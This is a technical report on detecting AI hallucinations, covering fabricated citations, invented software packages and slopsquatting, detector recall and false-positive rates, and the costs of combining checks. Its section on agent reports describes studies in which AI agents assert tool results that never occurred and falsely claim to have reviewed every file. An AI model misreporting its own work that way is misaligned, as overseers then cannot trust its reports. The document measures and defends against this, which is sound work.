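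When İlter flagged references that matched nothing or had the wrong identifier, only five of the 49 flagged references were fabricated. The other eight fabrications were among 277 partial matches, so he had to review 326 references to find these 13. Comparing authors helped less than one might expect, because searching for an altered title often didn't find the real paper. He may also have missed some fabrications, since he didn't compare authors when the title matched.

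The original study flagged 939 citations but missed all 13 fabrications. Its software joined identifiers to the text that followed them, then treated the results as invented. It also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, including three that together contained nine of the fabrications.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose 5 of 1,000 references are invented, and a checker has 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. On average, it will flag 4.75 of the 5 invented references, but also 19.9 of the 995 real ones, so only about 19% of its flags will be correct.

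A person can check 25 flagged references much faster than 1,000, so this checker is still useful. But a system that automatically deleted every flagged reference would delete about four real ones for each invented one.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, had an even lower success rate. Reviewers checked 464 candidates manually and confirmed only 30 (about 6%) as invented, though they were deliberately conservative.

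Current tools also have false-positive rates much higher than 2%. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five of them on 104 references from three documents, and 33 of the references were invented or otherwise faulty. The last column shows the results that the measured rates would give for 1,000 references, 5 of them invented.

| Tool | Recall | False-positive rate | Expected flags per 1,000 |
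|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% | 509 |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% | 481 |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% | 397 |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% | 746 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% | 283 |

At these rates, no more than about 1% of the flags would be right. HalRef flagged a slightly larger share of the correct references than of the faulty ones, so its flags were no better than chance. The test was small, and the faulty references included real works with wrong details, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Before using any such tool, a team should test it on reference lists the team has already verified by hand.

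### Estimating how many references are invented

An imperfect lookup can still give a good estimate of the overall rate of nonexistent references if researchers know how often it fails on real ones. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to audit 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles.

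They searched for each title in a combined copy of OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, another large index. According to Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, a title matched a record if any of these conditions held:

- The two titles differed by at most three single-character edits.
- The longer title began or ended with the shorter one, which had at least ten letters or digits.
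- The number of characters to insert or delete was at most a tenth of the titles' combined length.

This matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed references to non-academic material and corrected badly parsed titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, Zhao and colleagues searched Google Scholar, which also lists works found only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented reference can create its own entry. To avoid counting such entries as real papers, they required at least three citations or mentions if Google Scholar had no record of the paper itself.

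They counted as invented only the increase in unmatched references since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because a small, fairly steady share had already gone unmatched before then due to parsing errors and gaps in the indexes. They also adjusted for changes in which journals and other venues authors cited. By August 2025, the increase was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. They projected the trend to the end of the year and estimated 146,932 invented citations in 2025.

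That total is less precise than it looks, because the last months are a projection and nearly two thirds of the August count came from PubMed Central, where the researchers checked only a 10% sample of papers. The method also assumes that the ordinary failure rate stayed the same after 2022. However, when people checked 100 unmatched references from each collection by hand, the share that were invented was consistent with the estimates. The true number may well be higher, because the audit excluded references without titles and would miss a real title with invented authors.

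Zhao and colleagues estimate that 85.3% of the invented references in a set of bioRxiv preprints were still there after peer review and publication.

In a May 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz and colleagues used PubMed identifiers to look for fabricated references. According to HealthDay (2026), they examined 2,471,758 papers from PubMed Central and checked the 97.1 million of 125.6 million references that had such an identifier. As Badalova and Mayr describe the method, a reference counted as fabricated if its identifier led to a different work and its title was missing from the major databases.

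Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a letter that reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. According to the article, the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Topaz put the system's accuracy at 91% in an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. This is presumably its precision, because Practical Neurology reports that the validation estimated precision but not recall. Recall is probably low, because the letter reports about one fabrication per 24,000 references checked, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimate about one in 370 for PubMed Central in August 2025. The two audits cover different periods, but the gap is probably due more to the letter's exclusion of references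 without a PubMed identifier, which invented articles usually lack.

### Gaps that cause false alarms

Most of the 326 references İlter reviewed were real works that his automatic search had failed to match. Another 79 cited material such as blog posts, theses and technical reports, which scholarly indexes cover poorly. Zhao and colleagues had similar trouble with non-English articles.

| Gap | What looks invented | Remedy |
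|---|---|---|
| Poor coverage | Theses, reports, workshop papers, blog posts | Search the publisher's or institution's own site |
| Language | Articles cited under a translated title | Search for the original title or use a national index |
| Renaming | Preprints that later changed title | Compare the titles of all versions |
| Damaged text | References extracted from a PDF | Read the original file, and report parsing failures separately |
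| Old copy of an index | Recent papers and software | Search the live index |
| Failed request | Any item | Try again, then record "not checked" |

A free database of court decisions may lack a real but obscure ruling. But a legal citation often gives the volume and page of a published series, which work much like an identifier. The checker can look up that page and compare the case name.

Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes the Mellea Legal Requirements Checker, an open-source tool that extracts the case citations from a document, verifies that each one is authentic, and checks whether the case supports the text. The developers tested it on 26 public court filings that contained false citations. It takes about eight minutes per document, which is fast enough for a lawyer to use before filing a brief but too slow for a live chatbot.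 The announcement gives no recall or false-positive rate, so a law firm would need to test the tool on filings the firm has already checked.

### Software packages

Model-written code may include an instruction to install a package that doesn't exist. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 answers to programming questions from five recent models and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of their package mentions were invented. Churilov checked names against the live PyPI (Python) and npm (JavaScript) registries, using two methods for each, and counted a name as absent only if both methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart.

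Earlier versions of the study used saved package lists that lacked recent packages. They also confused the name used to import a package with the name used to install it. For example, Python code imports scikit-image as "skimage", so "import skimage" is correct but "pip install skimage" is not. Correcting these problems lowered every model's hallucination rate by about a fifth.

A package that exists can be more dangerous than one that doesn't, because installing a missing package fails, while an attacker can register a name that models often invent and fill the package with malware. This tactic is called slopsquatting. Churilov found that at least 23 model-suggested names had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed. Within six months, someone had registered about 1% of the invented names. A checker should therefore compare the package's creation date with the date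 of the answer, since a package created afterwards doesn't make the suggestion valid.

Even an older package may be the wrong one. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a classifier flagged 179 package names in models' answers, and about half existed on PyPI as squatted names or low-quality lookalikes. The safest policy is to let an agent install only packages from an approved list and have a person review anything else.

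### Actions that an agent reports

The simplest way to check an agent's report is to compare it with the log of the agent's tool calls, which are its requests to other software such as an email service or a search engine. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) marks a run as fabricated if the log contains no tool output but the final answer asserts a result or action that would need a tool. The rule excludes refusals and statements of what the agent intends to do.

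*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) adds a signed receipt for every tool call. The software that runs the tools records the tool's name, the time, the number of results and some key facts. It also stores short codes computed from the input and output, then signs the record with a secret key that the model never receives. A checker can then compare the agent's claims with the receipts. If the agent reports five emails from Alice and the receipt records three, the checker flags the number.

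Basu tested this on 1,800 scenarios in four languages. Of these, 600 had no errors, and he made the other 1,200 by inserting six types of error into correct responses. For fabricated tool calls, he added references to call identifiers that didn't exist. Receipts caught 94.2% of these, while self-consistency, a repeated-sampling check that compares two answers, caught 38%. Over all six types, receipts caught 91% of the errors and self-consistency caught 45%, with false-positive rates of 4% and 12% respectively.

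The comparison mainly shows the value of having a log, since self-consistency had no access to one. The inserted errors were also unusually easy to catch with a receipt check. A real agent may write "I've emailed the report" without giving an identifier, and the checker must then work out which tool and call the sentence refers to. The signature adds little if the agent can't alter the log, so many teams could start with an ordinary log.

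A checker has to confirm that a tool call happened and compare its details with what the agent claimed. In one test in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent sent an email that mentioned an attached handbook, but its tool call included no attachment.

A detector should also check whether the tool call succeeded. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents in 2,100 runs with deliberately caused tool failures. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact, typically because the agent accepted faulty data without retrying or reporting the problem. A monitor that checked tool outputs and told the agent what to correct reduced these fabrications from 17.3% of runs to 10.8%.

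Agents' false reports about their own work can be far more common than invented references. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review and checked the logs to see which files they opened. A file counted as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool's output. The agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, and in 52.8% of those incomplete runs they explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything. These false claims occurred in 36% of all runs, so most flags would be correct on this task even if the checker had a 4% false-positive rate.

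Code determined which files the agents had opened, and a language model only judged what each report claimed about them. Smyth and colleagues also had to collect the logs of any subagents, the helper agents that a main agent delegates work to. Without those logs, an honest report that a file had been read would have looked false if only a subagent had read it.

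## Which methods catch which types: the measured recall

*HalluScan* argues that NLI suits faithfulness errors because the evidence for them is in the input. This argument favours entailment models for both intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, since an extrinsic claim's lack of support can also be checked against the source. A common rule of thumb instead assigns entailment models to intrinsic hallucinations and LLM judges to extrinsic ones, presumably because an entailment model can compare a claim with the source but has little world knowledge, while a large model has enough to recognise an invention.

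Measured recall doesn't follow the rule either. Most detectors, including entailment models, catch a larger share of unsupported additions than of contradictions. In the best-known comparison that includes an LLM judge, the dataset and the prompt affected recall more than the type of error did.

### Recall on news summaries

That comparison uses AggreFact, a benchmark from *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) that combines nine collections of labelled summaries. A 2023 revision includes ChatGPT. The summaries cover two sets of news articles, CNN/DM and XSum. The CNN/DM summaries mostly stay close to the article's wording, while the XSum summaries rephrase it more and contain more errors. The table gives recall on summaries whose only error was a wrong or unsupported noun phrase.

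| Method | CNN/DM, intrinsic | CNN/DM, extrinsic | XSum, intrinsic | XSum, extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-ZS (entailment) | 66.1% | 81.8% | 50.0% | 48.6% |
| SummaC-Conv (entailment) | 62.8% | 76.4% | 54.1% | 64.5% |
| QuestEval (questions) | 62.8% | 72.3% | 33.2% | 40.6% |
| QAFactEval (questions) | 56.3% | 79.1% | 66.8% | 55.1% |
| ChatGPT, yes/no prompt without examples | 56.3% | 63.2% | 83.2% | 74.2% |

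On CNN/DM, all five methods caught a larger share of the extrinsic errors than of the intrinsic ones. SummaC-ZS beat ChatGPT there by 10 points on intrinsic errors and 19 on extrinsic ones. On XSum, ChatGPT beat SummaC-ZS by 33 points on intrinsic errors and 26 on extrinsic ones. The rule assigns extrinsic errors to the judge, so it predicts the opposite pattern on both datasets.

The figures here come from the paper's results table. In that table, ChatGPT caught more errors of every type on XSum than on CNN/DM when given the yes/no prompt, although the paper's discussion describes its recall as 20 to 30% higher on CNN/DM.

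The ranking changed again with a different prompt. When ChatGPT scored each summary from 0 to 100, its recall on intrinsic noun-phrase errors rose from 56% to 65% on CNN/DM and fell from 83% to 56% on XSum.

These figures are mainly of historical interest because about nine in ten of the summaries came from systems already outdated in 2022, and current judges are much better than ChatGPT was in 2023. The type labels are also uncertain. Annotators of one collection found more intrinsic errors in summaries by the model BART, while annotators of another found more extrinsic ones.

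### Why recall needs a false-positive rate

The XSum results make ChatGPT look like an excellent detector. Its recall over all types of error, weighted by their number, was 82%. But its balanced accuracy on summaries by the newest systems was only about 63%. Since balanced accuracy averages recall with the share of sound summaries left alone, that share was about:

2 × 63% − 82% = 44%

ChatGPT therefore flagged roughly 56% of the sound summaries. The estimate is rough because most of the errors came from two groups of older systems, on which ChatGPT's balanced accuracy was 60% and 69%. Its false-positive rates on those groups would be 62% and 44%, respectively, both too high for most uses.

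The same calculation for CNN/DM gives a false-positive rate of about 8% for ChatGPT and 21% for SummaC-ZS. It uses balanced accuracy on the oldest systems, which wrote 79% of the summaries in that test. SummaC-ZS caught more errors there partly because it flagged more summaries overall, both correct and incorrect. The two methods had similar balanced accuracy, at 76% for SummaC-ZS and 74% for ChatGPT.

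False positives matter less when we compare one detector's recall on two types of error, because they come from the same error-free summaries in both cases. SummaC-ZS's higher recall on extrinsic errors in CNN/DM therefore probably reflects a real difference between the types.

Recent judges have the same problem. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared five decision models with gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model. On RAGTruth, gpt-6-sol and Perplexity's decision model, pplx, both had a balanced accuracy of 82.7% but made opposite errors. The last two columns show the expected results for 1,000 answers, 50 of which contain a hallucination.

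| Judge | Recall | False-positive rate | Hallucinated answers caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 94.1% | 28.8% | 47 | 274 |
| pplx | 68.5% | 3.2% | 34 | 30 |

Compared with pplx, gpt-6-sol catches 13 more hallucinated answers but raises 244 more false alarms. A team that compared only recall would always choose gpt-6-sol, but if a person has to check every flag, the team might prefer pplx. A team that must not miss errors might accept the extra false alarms.

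Another fair way to compare detectors is to let each one flag the same amount of text. *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (Kaman, 2026) does this with links between pairs of words in RAGTruth answers. The 20% of links that SelfCheckGPT scored as riskiest included 50% of the hallucinated links. Kaman's detector, which combines repeated sampling, entailment against the source and the model's token probabilities, caught 60% when flagging the same share of links.

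### Errors made from the source's own words

*BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) controls for differences between summaries by using 889 pairs that differ in a single error. Annotators made the smallest edit that would introduce one error into a human-written CNN/DM summary. The researchers specified the error type for 693 pairs, and the annotators chose freely for the other 196.

BUMP defines an intrinsic error as one built from information in the article. For example, an article valued a drug haul at more than $105 million, and an annotator changed the value to $250 million, taking the number from the article's mention of 250 kilograms of cocaine. An extrinsic error uses information that the article doesn't contain.

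Ma and colleagues ran 12 automatic metrics on the pairs. For the 693 pairs with a specified type, the table shows how often five of these metrics scored the altered summary lower than the original, and each metric's AUROC for separating the two. BARTScore measures how probable a summary is according to a model trained to summarise, and ROUGE-2 counts the two-word sequences a summary shares with the article.

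| Metric | Lower score, intrinsic | Lower score, extrinsic | AUROC, intrinsic | AUROC, extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 92.3% | 93.3% | 0.605 | 0.598 |
| QAFactEval (questions) | 84.7% | 88.1% | 0.721 | 0.756 |
| SummaC (entailment) | 70.3% | 74.0% | 0.561 | 0.579 |
| Q² (questions) | 64.1% | 71.0% | 0.644 | 0.665 |
| ROUGE-2 | 57.1% | 77.7% | 0.523 | 0.546 |

All 12 metrics ranked a smaller share of the pairs correctly when the error was intrinsic, and nine also had a lower AUROC on intrinsic errors. The gap was usually small for metrics designed to check faithfulness and large for those that count shared words. This supports Ma and colleagues' explanation that intrinsic errors are harder to detect because their words already appear in the article.

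However, BUMP defines its types differently from this report, by whether the wrong words appear in the source. In one example, thieves used an elevator shaft, and an annotator changed it to a staircase. BUMP counts this error as extrinsic because the article mentions no staircase, even though the claim contradicts the article. "Eighteen years" would also be extrinsic in BUMP, while a building time of "nineteen years" could be intrinsic because the source contains the number 19 in the opening date. The results are therefore better evidence about how reusing the source's words affects detection than about how well methods catch contradictions.

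AUROC is more relevant to a live system, which has to judge an answer without a corrected version to compare it with. BARTScore ranked 92% of all the specified pairs correctly but had an AUROC of only 0.60, because summaries of different articles get very different scores. QAFactEval had the highest AUROC, 0.72. The test included no LLM judges or newer entailment models.

Whether a metric detects some errors also depends on how it divides the text. SummaC gave the altered summary a lower score in only 47% of the pairs with a wrong pronoun or reference, and its AUROC on these was 0.50, the same as guessing. It checks one sentence at a time, and that sentence often doesn't show whom a pronoun refers to. In *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022) found a similar limit in 408 summaries of scientific papers and government reports. SummaC's agreement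 with human ratings came largely from detecting wrong names and facts that weren't in the document, while BARTScore better detected wrongly linked sentences. Averaging the two scores raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.32 to 0.38 on the scientific papers and from 0.51 to 0.59 on the reports.

### Contradictions and additions labelled separately

RAGTruth's labels are closer to the definitions used here, because they separate conflicts with the source from baseless information. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, August 2026) used them to test a detector with 400 million parameters. The detector masks each token of the answer in turn and tries to predict it from the source. If no part of the source gives a confident prediction, it flags the token. The table gives the share of hallucinated characters that the detector caught.

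| RAGTruth label | Answers to questions | Summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evident addition | 87.6% | 50.1% | 75.8% |
| Subtle addition | 91.2% | 37.7% | 82.9% |
| Evident conflict | 14.0% | 16.6% | 15.8% |
| Subtle conflict | – | 18.3% | 18.3% |

The detector's overall recall on answers to questions was 83%, although it missed 86% of the text that conflicted with the source. Conflicts made up less than a tenth of the hallucinated text in those answers, so missing most of them had little effect on overall recall. In the summaries, conflicts made up about a third of the hallucinated text.

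Yamada and Arase attribute the missed conflicts to their detector's reliance on similarity. A contradiction usually has a closely related passage in the source, which raises the confidence score. In one case, a pharmacists' association opposed certain laws, but the answer claimed that it had urged them. The detector matched "urged" to "oppose" with a confidence of 0.787, above the threshold of 0.68, so the error passed. "Eighteen years to build" could pass for the same reason, since the source mentions "about eight years of construction".

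The detector also raised many false alarms. Its precision was 41% on answers to questions and 43% on summaries, compared with 67% and 60% for LettuceDetect. The gap in recall between additions and conflicts is too large for labelling errors to explain, but it may be specific to this method, since an entailment model trained on contradictory pairs has at least learned to distinguish "urged" from "opposed".

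A detector trained on labelled examples of each type had a smaller gap. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter language model to name one of 11 types of error, mark the wrong words and correct them. Its test set, HADTest, has 2,248 outputs, half of them correct. GPT-4o inserted one error into each of the others, and two annotators checked them. Six of the 11 types matter most here.

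| Type of error | Precision | Recall | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction with the input | 82% | 63% | 150 |
| Unsupported addition | 86% | 83% | 127 |
| Single wrong fact | 41% | 32% | 66 |
| Wrong inference from several facts | 69% | 17% | 54 |
| Fabricated entity | 90% | 74% | 74 |
| Invented claim about a real entity | 97% | 55% | 67 |

An error counts toward these recall figures only if the model also named its type correctly. The model often confused contradictions of the input with contradictions inside the output, so it probably flagged more than 63% of the input contradictions as errors of some kind. It wrongly flagged 14% of the outputs without errors.

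The by-type results may also come from a weaker version of the model. Their average F1 is 66.9%, while the paper's main results give 76.3% for the same model and test. The order of the types is more reliable than the exact percentages.

RAGTruth's original labels missed many errors. Detectors probably miss many of these errors too, so measured recall is probably higher than true recall. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* classified 3,540 hallucinated spans that a re-annotation had added. About 39% were generalisations that went beyond the source, and 25% were numerical or logical inconsistencies. In one case, the source reported 100 sick people, five of them crew, but the answer changed this to 100 passengers and five crew.

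### Fabrications judged from memory

Xu and colleagues' detector recognised 74% of fabricated entities but only 32% of single wrong facts. Confirming either kind of error requires outside knowledge, but a planted invention can be conspicuous. For example, one output attributed the colour of tropical seas to an underwater crystal network called the "Sapphire Lattice". A model can flag that claim as doubtful without recalling the right explanation.

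When Xu and colleagues added a retrieved Wikipedia passage to the input, F1 rose from 81% to 98% on fabricated entities, from 70% to 88% on invented claims about real entities, and from 27% to 52% on wrong inferences. It rose only from 36% to 38% on single wrong facts, presumably because the passages often lacked the fact in question.

Liu and colleagues tested whether judges also detect natural fabrications more easily than factual contradictions. They used HADTest and FAVABench, a collection of 460 passages by ChatGPT and Llama models in which people had marked the errors. The judges saw only the question and the answer, and couldn't search. The table gives gpt-6-sol's results.

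| Collection | Type | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADTest (planted errors) | Factual contradiction | 72% | 12% |
| HADTest (planted errors) | Fabrication | 92% | 7% |
| FAVABench (natural errors) | Factual contradiction | 83% | 48% |
| FAVABench (natural errors) | Fabrication | 59% | 22% |

All six judges had a balanced accuracy 12 to 18 points higher on fabrications than on contradictions on HADTest, but there was no consistent gap on FAVABench. Fabrications therefore seem easier to detect at least partly because of how GPT-4o planted them.

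This study uses "fabrication" broadly, to include exaggerations. FAVABench has a separate label for invented things, but only 48 answers have it. The false-positive rates below are for the whole fabrication test on FAVABench.

| Judge | Recall on invented things | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 100% | 48% |
| jev | 85% | 34% |
| gpt-6-sol | 71% | 22% |
| pplx | 67% | 16% |

The judges with higher recall also flagged more sound answers, so the perfect recall of gpt-6-luna, OpenAI's decision model, is much less impressive than it looks. With 48 answers, the 95% confidence interval for gpt-6-sol's recall is 57% to 82%.

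These are the closest measurements to fabrication as this report defines it, but they don't give separate results for references or software packages. The *Journal of Harbour Engineering* sounds like many real journals, so a judge working from memory has less reason for flagging it than for flagging the Sapphire Lattice.

### Coverage by method and type

The coverage table combines these results with some from earlier sections. "Measured" means a study tested the method on that type or a close equivalent. "Inferred" means the expected result follows from how the method works. "Untested" means there is neither a measurement nor a safe inference. Percentages are recall unless marked otherwise. They come from different tests with different false-positive rates, so they are more useful for comparing types within a row than for ranking methods.

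| Method | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Fabrication | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | Measured: 66% (SummaC-ZS, CNN/DM) | Measured: 82% (same test) | Inferred: flags an invented item if the source omits it, but can't show that it doesn't exist | The source |
| Span detector that predicts words from the source | Measured: 16–18% (RAGTruth) | Measured: 76–83% (RAGTruth) | Inferred: same as for an entailment model | The source |
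| QA-based check | Measured: 56% (QAFactEval, CNN/DM) | Measured: 79% (same test) | Inferred: finds no answer in the source, but can't show that the item doesn't exist | The source |
| LLM judge with a source | Measured: 56% on CNN/DM, 83% on XSum (ChatGPT) | Measured: 63% on CNN/DM, 74% on XSum (ChatGPT); 40% on true additions (FaithJudge) | Inferred: flags an item that the source omits, unless the judge relies on memory | The source |
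| Language model fine-tuned on each type | Measured: 63% (HAD) | Measured: 83% (HAD) | Measured: 74% of planted entities (HAD) | The source, or the model's own knowledge for fabrications |
| LLM judge without a source | Inferred: catches only claims that it also believes false | Measured on false claims only: 72–83% (gpt-6-sol) | Measured: 71% of natural inventions (gpt-6-sol) | The judge's own knowledge |
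| Check against outside evidence | Untested: a claim can contradict the source and still agree with other evidence | Measured on answers without a source: 64% of unsupported claims (EAVer) | Measured on planted entities only: F1 of 98% (HAD with Wikipedia) | The web, an encyclopedia or another collection |
| Repeated-sampling check | Measured: AUROC of 0.47 on passages that contradict themselves (semantic entropy, one model) | Measured: better than on intrinsic errors, in questions without a source | Inferred: catches inventions that vary between runs and misses those that repeat | More answers from the same model |
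| Existence lookup | Inferred: none, unless the claim names something invented | Inferred: only invented items | Measured: 55–97% of faulty references, with false-positive rates of 28–75% | A suitable index or register |
| Log of tool calls | Inferred: only false reports about the agent's actions | Inferred: only false reports about the agent's actions | Measured: 94% of planted tool calls | A complete log that the agent can't alter |

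## Costs, thresholds and ways to combine methods

No method in the coverage table does well on all three types of hallucination, so most systems need more than one. Every extra check costs money and takes time. It can also increase or reduce false alarms, depending on how a team combines the verdicts.

### What each check costs

For most of these checks, the cost comes from the tokens a model reads and writes. The table lists prices in dollars per million tokens as of the start of December 2026, taken from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The price of GPT-6 Luna comes from another OpenAI price page.

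| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (doubles on 1 January 2027) | $0.75 | $3.75 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |

Suppose a system writes an answer of ten claims from a 3,000-token source. The cost formulas use these quantities:

- S = 3,000 tokens of source, and A = 300 tokens of answer
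- c = 10 claims of t = 30 tokens each
- I = 200 tokens of instructions, and v = 50 tokens for a verdict with a short quotation
- q = 20 questions, two for each claim
- n = 5 extra answers to the same prompt
- u = 10 claims that need a web search, each returning E = 2,500 tokens, which is Anthropic's figure for an average web page

| Method | Model runs | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost at $2/$10 | Cost at $0.10/$0.50 |
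|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the answer into claims | 1 | I + A = 500 | c × t = 300 | $0.004 | $0.0002 |
| Entailment model, 350-token chunks | c × 9 chunks = 90 | c × (S + 9t) = 32,700 | None | Own hardware | Own hardware |
| Span detector | 1 | S + A = 3,300 | None | Own hardware | Own hardware |
| QA-based check, small models | 4q = 80 | q × (S + 2A + 80) = 73,600 | Short answers | Own hardware | Own hardware |
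| QA-based check, large model | 3 | 3I + S + A + 60q = 5,100 | 85q = 1,700 | $0.027 | $0.0014 |
| LLM judge, whole answer | 1 | I + S + A = 3,500 | v = 50 | $0.0075 | $0.0004 |
| LLM judge, all claims in one call | 1 | I + S + c × t = 3,500 | c × v = 500 | $0.012 | $0.0006 |
| LLM judge, one call per claim | c = 10 | c × (I + S + t) = 32,300 | c × v = 500 | $0.070 | $0.0035 |
| Outside evidence | u = 10, plus 10 searches | u × (I + E + t) = 27,300 | u × v = 500 | $0.160 | $0.103 |
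| Repeated sampling | n = 5, plus c × n = 50 entailment runs | n × (I + S) = 16,000 | n × A = 1,500 | $0.047 | $0.0024 |
| Existence lookup | None, but one search per item and index | None | None | No token cost | No token cost |

The QA rows assume 20 tokens per question and 10 per short answer. Any method that checks claims separately also needs the splitting step in the first row.

These estimates are close to the measurements in *HalluJudge* (2026), which checks whether AI-written code review comments fit the code. Its simplest prompt used about 3,000 input tokens and 85 output tokens per comment, which cost $0.004 with GPT-5.1 and $0.009 with Gemini 3.

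Judging ten claims in separate calls costs almost six times as much as judging them all in one call, mainly because the model has to read the source ten times. Prompt caching removes most of the difference. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol, storing the shared 3,200 tokens costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading them in each later call costs 5% of the normal price. The ten calls then cost about $0.016 instead of $0.070, but the first call has to store the text before the other nine can use it.

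Reasoning can cost more than the source text. Google Cloud, for example, charges for reasoning tokens at the output price. At $10 per million output tokens, 1,000 tokens of reasoning add $0.01 to a verdict, or $0.10 across ten separate calls.

When checking claims against outside evidence, the searches are often the main expense. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per 1,000 searches, so with a cheap judge the searches make up 97% of the bill. Searching only for the claims that the source check labelled "not mentioned" saves far more than switching models. If three of the ten claims need a search, the cost at $2/$10 falls from $0.160 to $0.048. Google charges $14 per 1,000 searches after 5,000 free searches a month, but doesn't charge for the tokens the search returns.

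Repeated sampling has to use the model that wrote the answer, so a team can't make it cheaper by switching to a smaller model. With Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the five extra answers would cost $0.19. For audits that aren't urgent, Anthropic and OpenAI halve their token prices on work sent in batches.

### Small checkers and hidden costs

A team that doesn't want to run its own small checker can rent one. Liu and colleagues list decision models at $0.02 to $0.24 per million input tokens, with negligible output cost. Ten calls for the example answer would cost between $0.0006 and $0.008.

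Checking the 2,675 RAGTruth answers in the test cost $0.09 with pplx and $10.97 with gpt-6-sol. The five decision models took 0.26 to 0.62 seconds per call, while gpt-6-sol took 2.0 seconds. Ten calls in a row would therefore take roughly 3 to 6 seconds with a decision model and 20 seconds with gpt-6-sol, but sending all ten at once can cut this to little more than the time of one call.

Some detectors appear to need little or no computation only because another part of the system does it. Li and colleagues account separately for preparing a detector's inputs, training it and producing a score. They warn that a listed scoring time of zero may leave out stored activations or feature extraction. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) makes a similar point about its own detector, a very small classifier that depends on several generated answers.

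Human review usually costs more than any of these automatic checks. If a reviewer paid $30 an hour takes one minute to check a flag, each flag costs $0.50, enough for 66 whole-answer judgements at $2/$10. So it's often worth paying for a second automatic check to remove false alarms.

### Three ways to combine two checks

Suppose a small checker has recall r₁, false-positive rate f₁ and cost k₁ per claim, and an LLM judge has r₂, f₂ and k₂. If p is the share of claims that are wrong, the small checker flags a share g = p × r₁ + (1 − p) × f₁ of all claims. The formulas below for combining the two assume that they make mistakes independently.

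| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if either flags | 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) | 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) | k₁ + k₂ |
| Flag only if both flag | r₁ × r₂ | f₁ × f₂ | k₁ + k₂ |
| Cascade: send only the small checker's flags to the judge | r₁ × r₂ | f₁ × f₂ | k₁ + g × k₂ |

The cascade gives the same verdicts as requiring both checks to flag a claim, because the judge can't change the outcome for claims the small checker has passed. It saves the cost of calling the judge on those claims.

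If 5% of 1,000 claims are wrong, the small checker, with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, flags 40 of the 50 wrong claims and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Its precision is 40 ÷ 135, or about 30%. The judge has 90% recall and a 20% false-positive rate. If it checks only those 135 claims, it flags 36 of the wrong ones and 19 of the sound ones. Precision rises to 36 ÷ 55, or about 65%, and recall falls to 72%.

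The small checker is a decision model that costs $0.02 per million tokens. The judge costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with one call per claim and no caching.

| Method | Wrong claims caught | False alarms | Precision | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small checker alone | 40 | 95 | 30% | $0.06 |
| Judge alone | 45 | 190 | 19% | $6.96 |
| Flag if either flags | 49 | 266 | 16% | $7.02 |
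| Flag only if both flag | 36 | 19 | 65% | $7.02 |
| Cascade | 36 | 19 | 65% | $1.00 |

The cascade adds $0.94 to the model bill but leaves 80 fewer flags to review, which saves $40 at $0.50 per flag. If every answer contained ten sound claims, the small checker alone would raise at least one false alarm on 65% of answers, and the cascade would do so on 18%.

But the cascade misses 14 errors instead of 10. Since the judge can't recover errors that the small checker passes, a cascade should usually start with a low threshold that flags more claims. If lowering the threshold raised the small checker's recall to 95% and its false-positive rate to 30%, the cascade would catch 43 errors with 57 false alarms, for $2.38.

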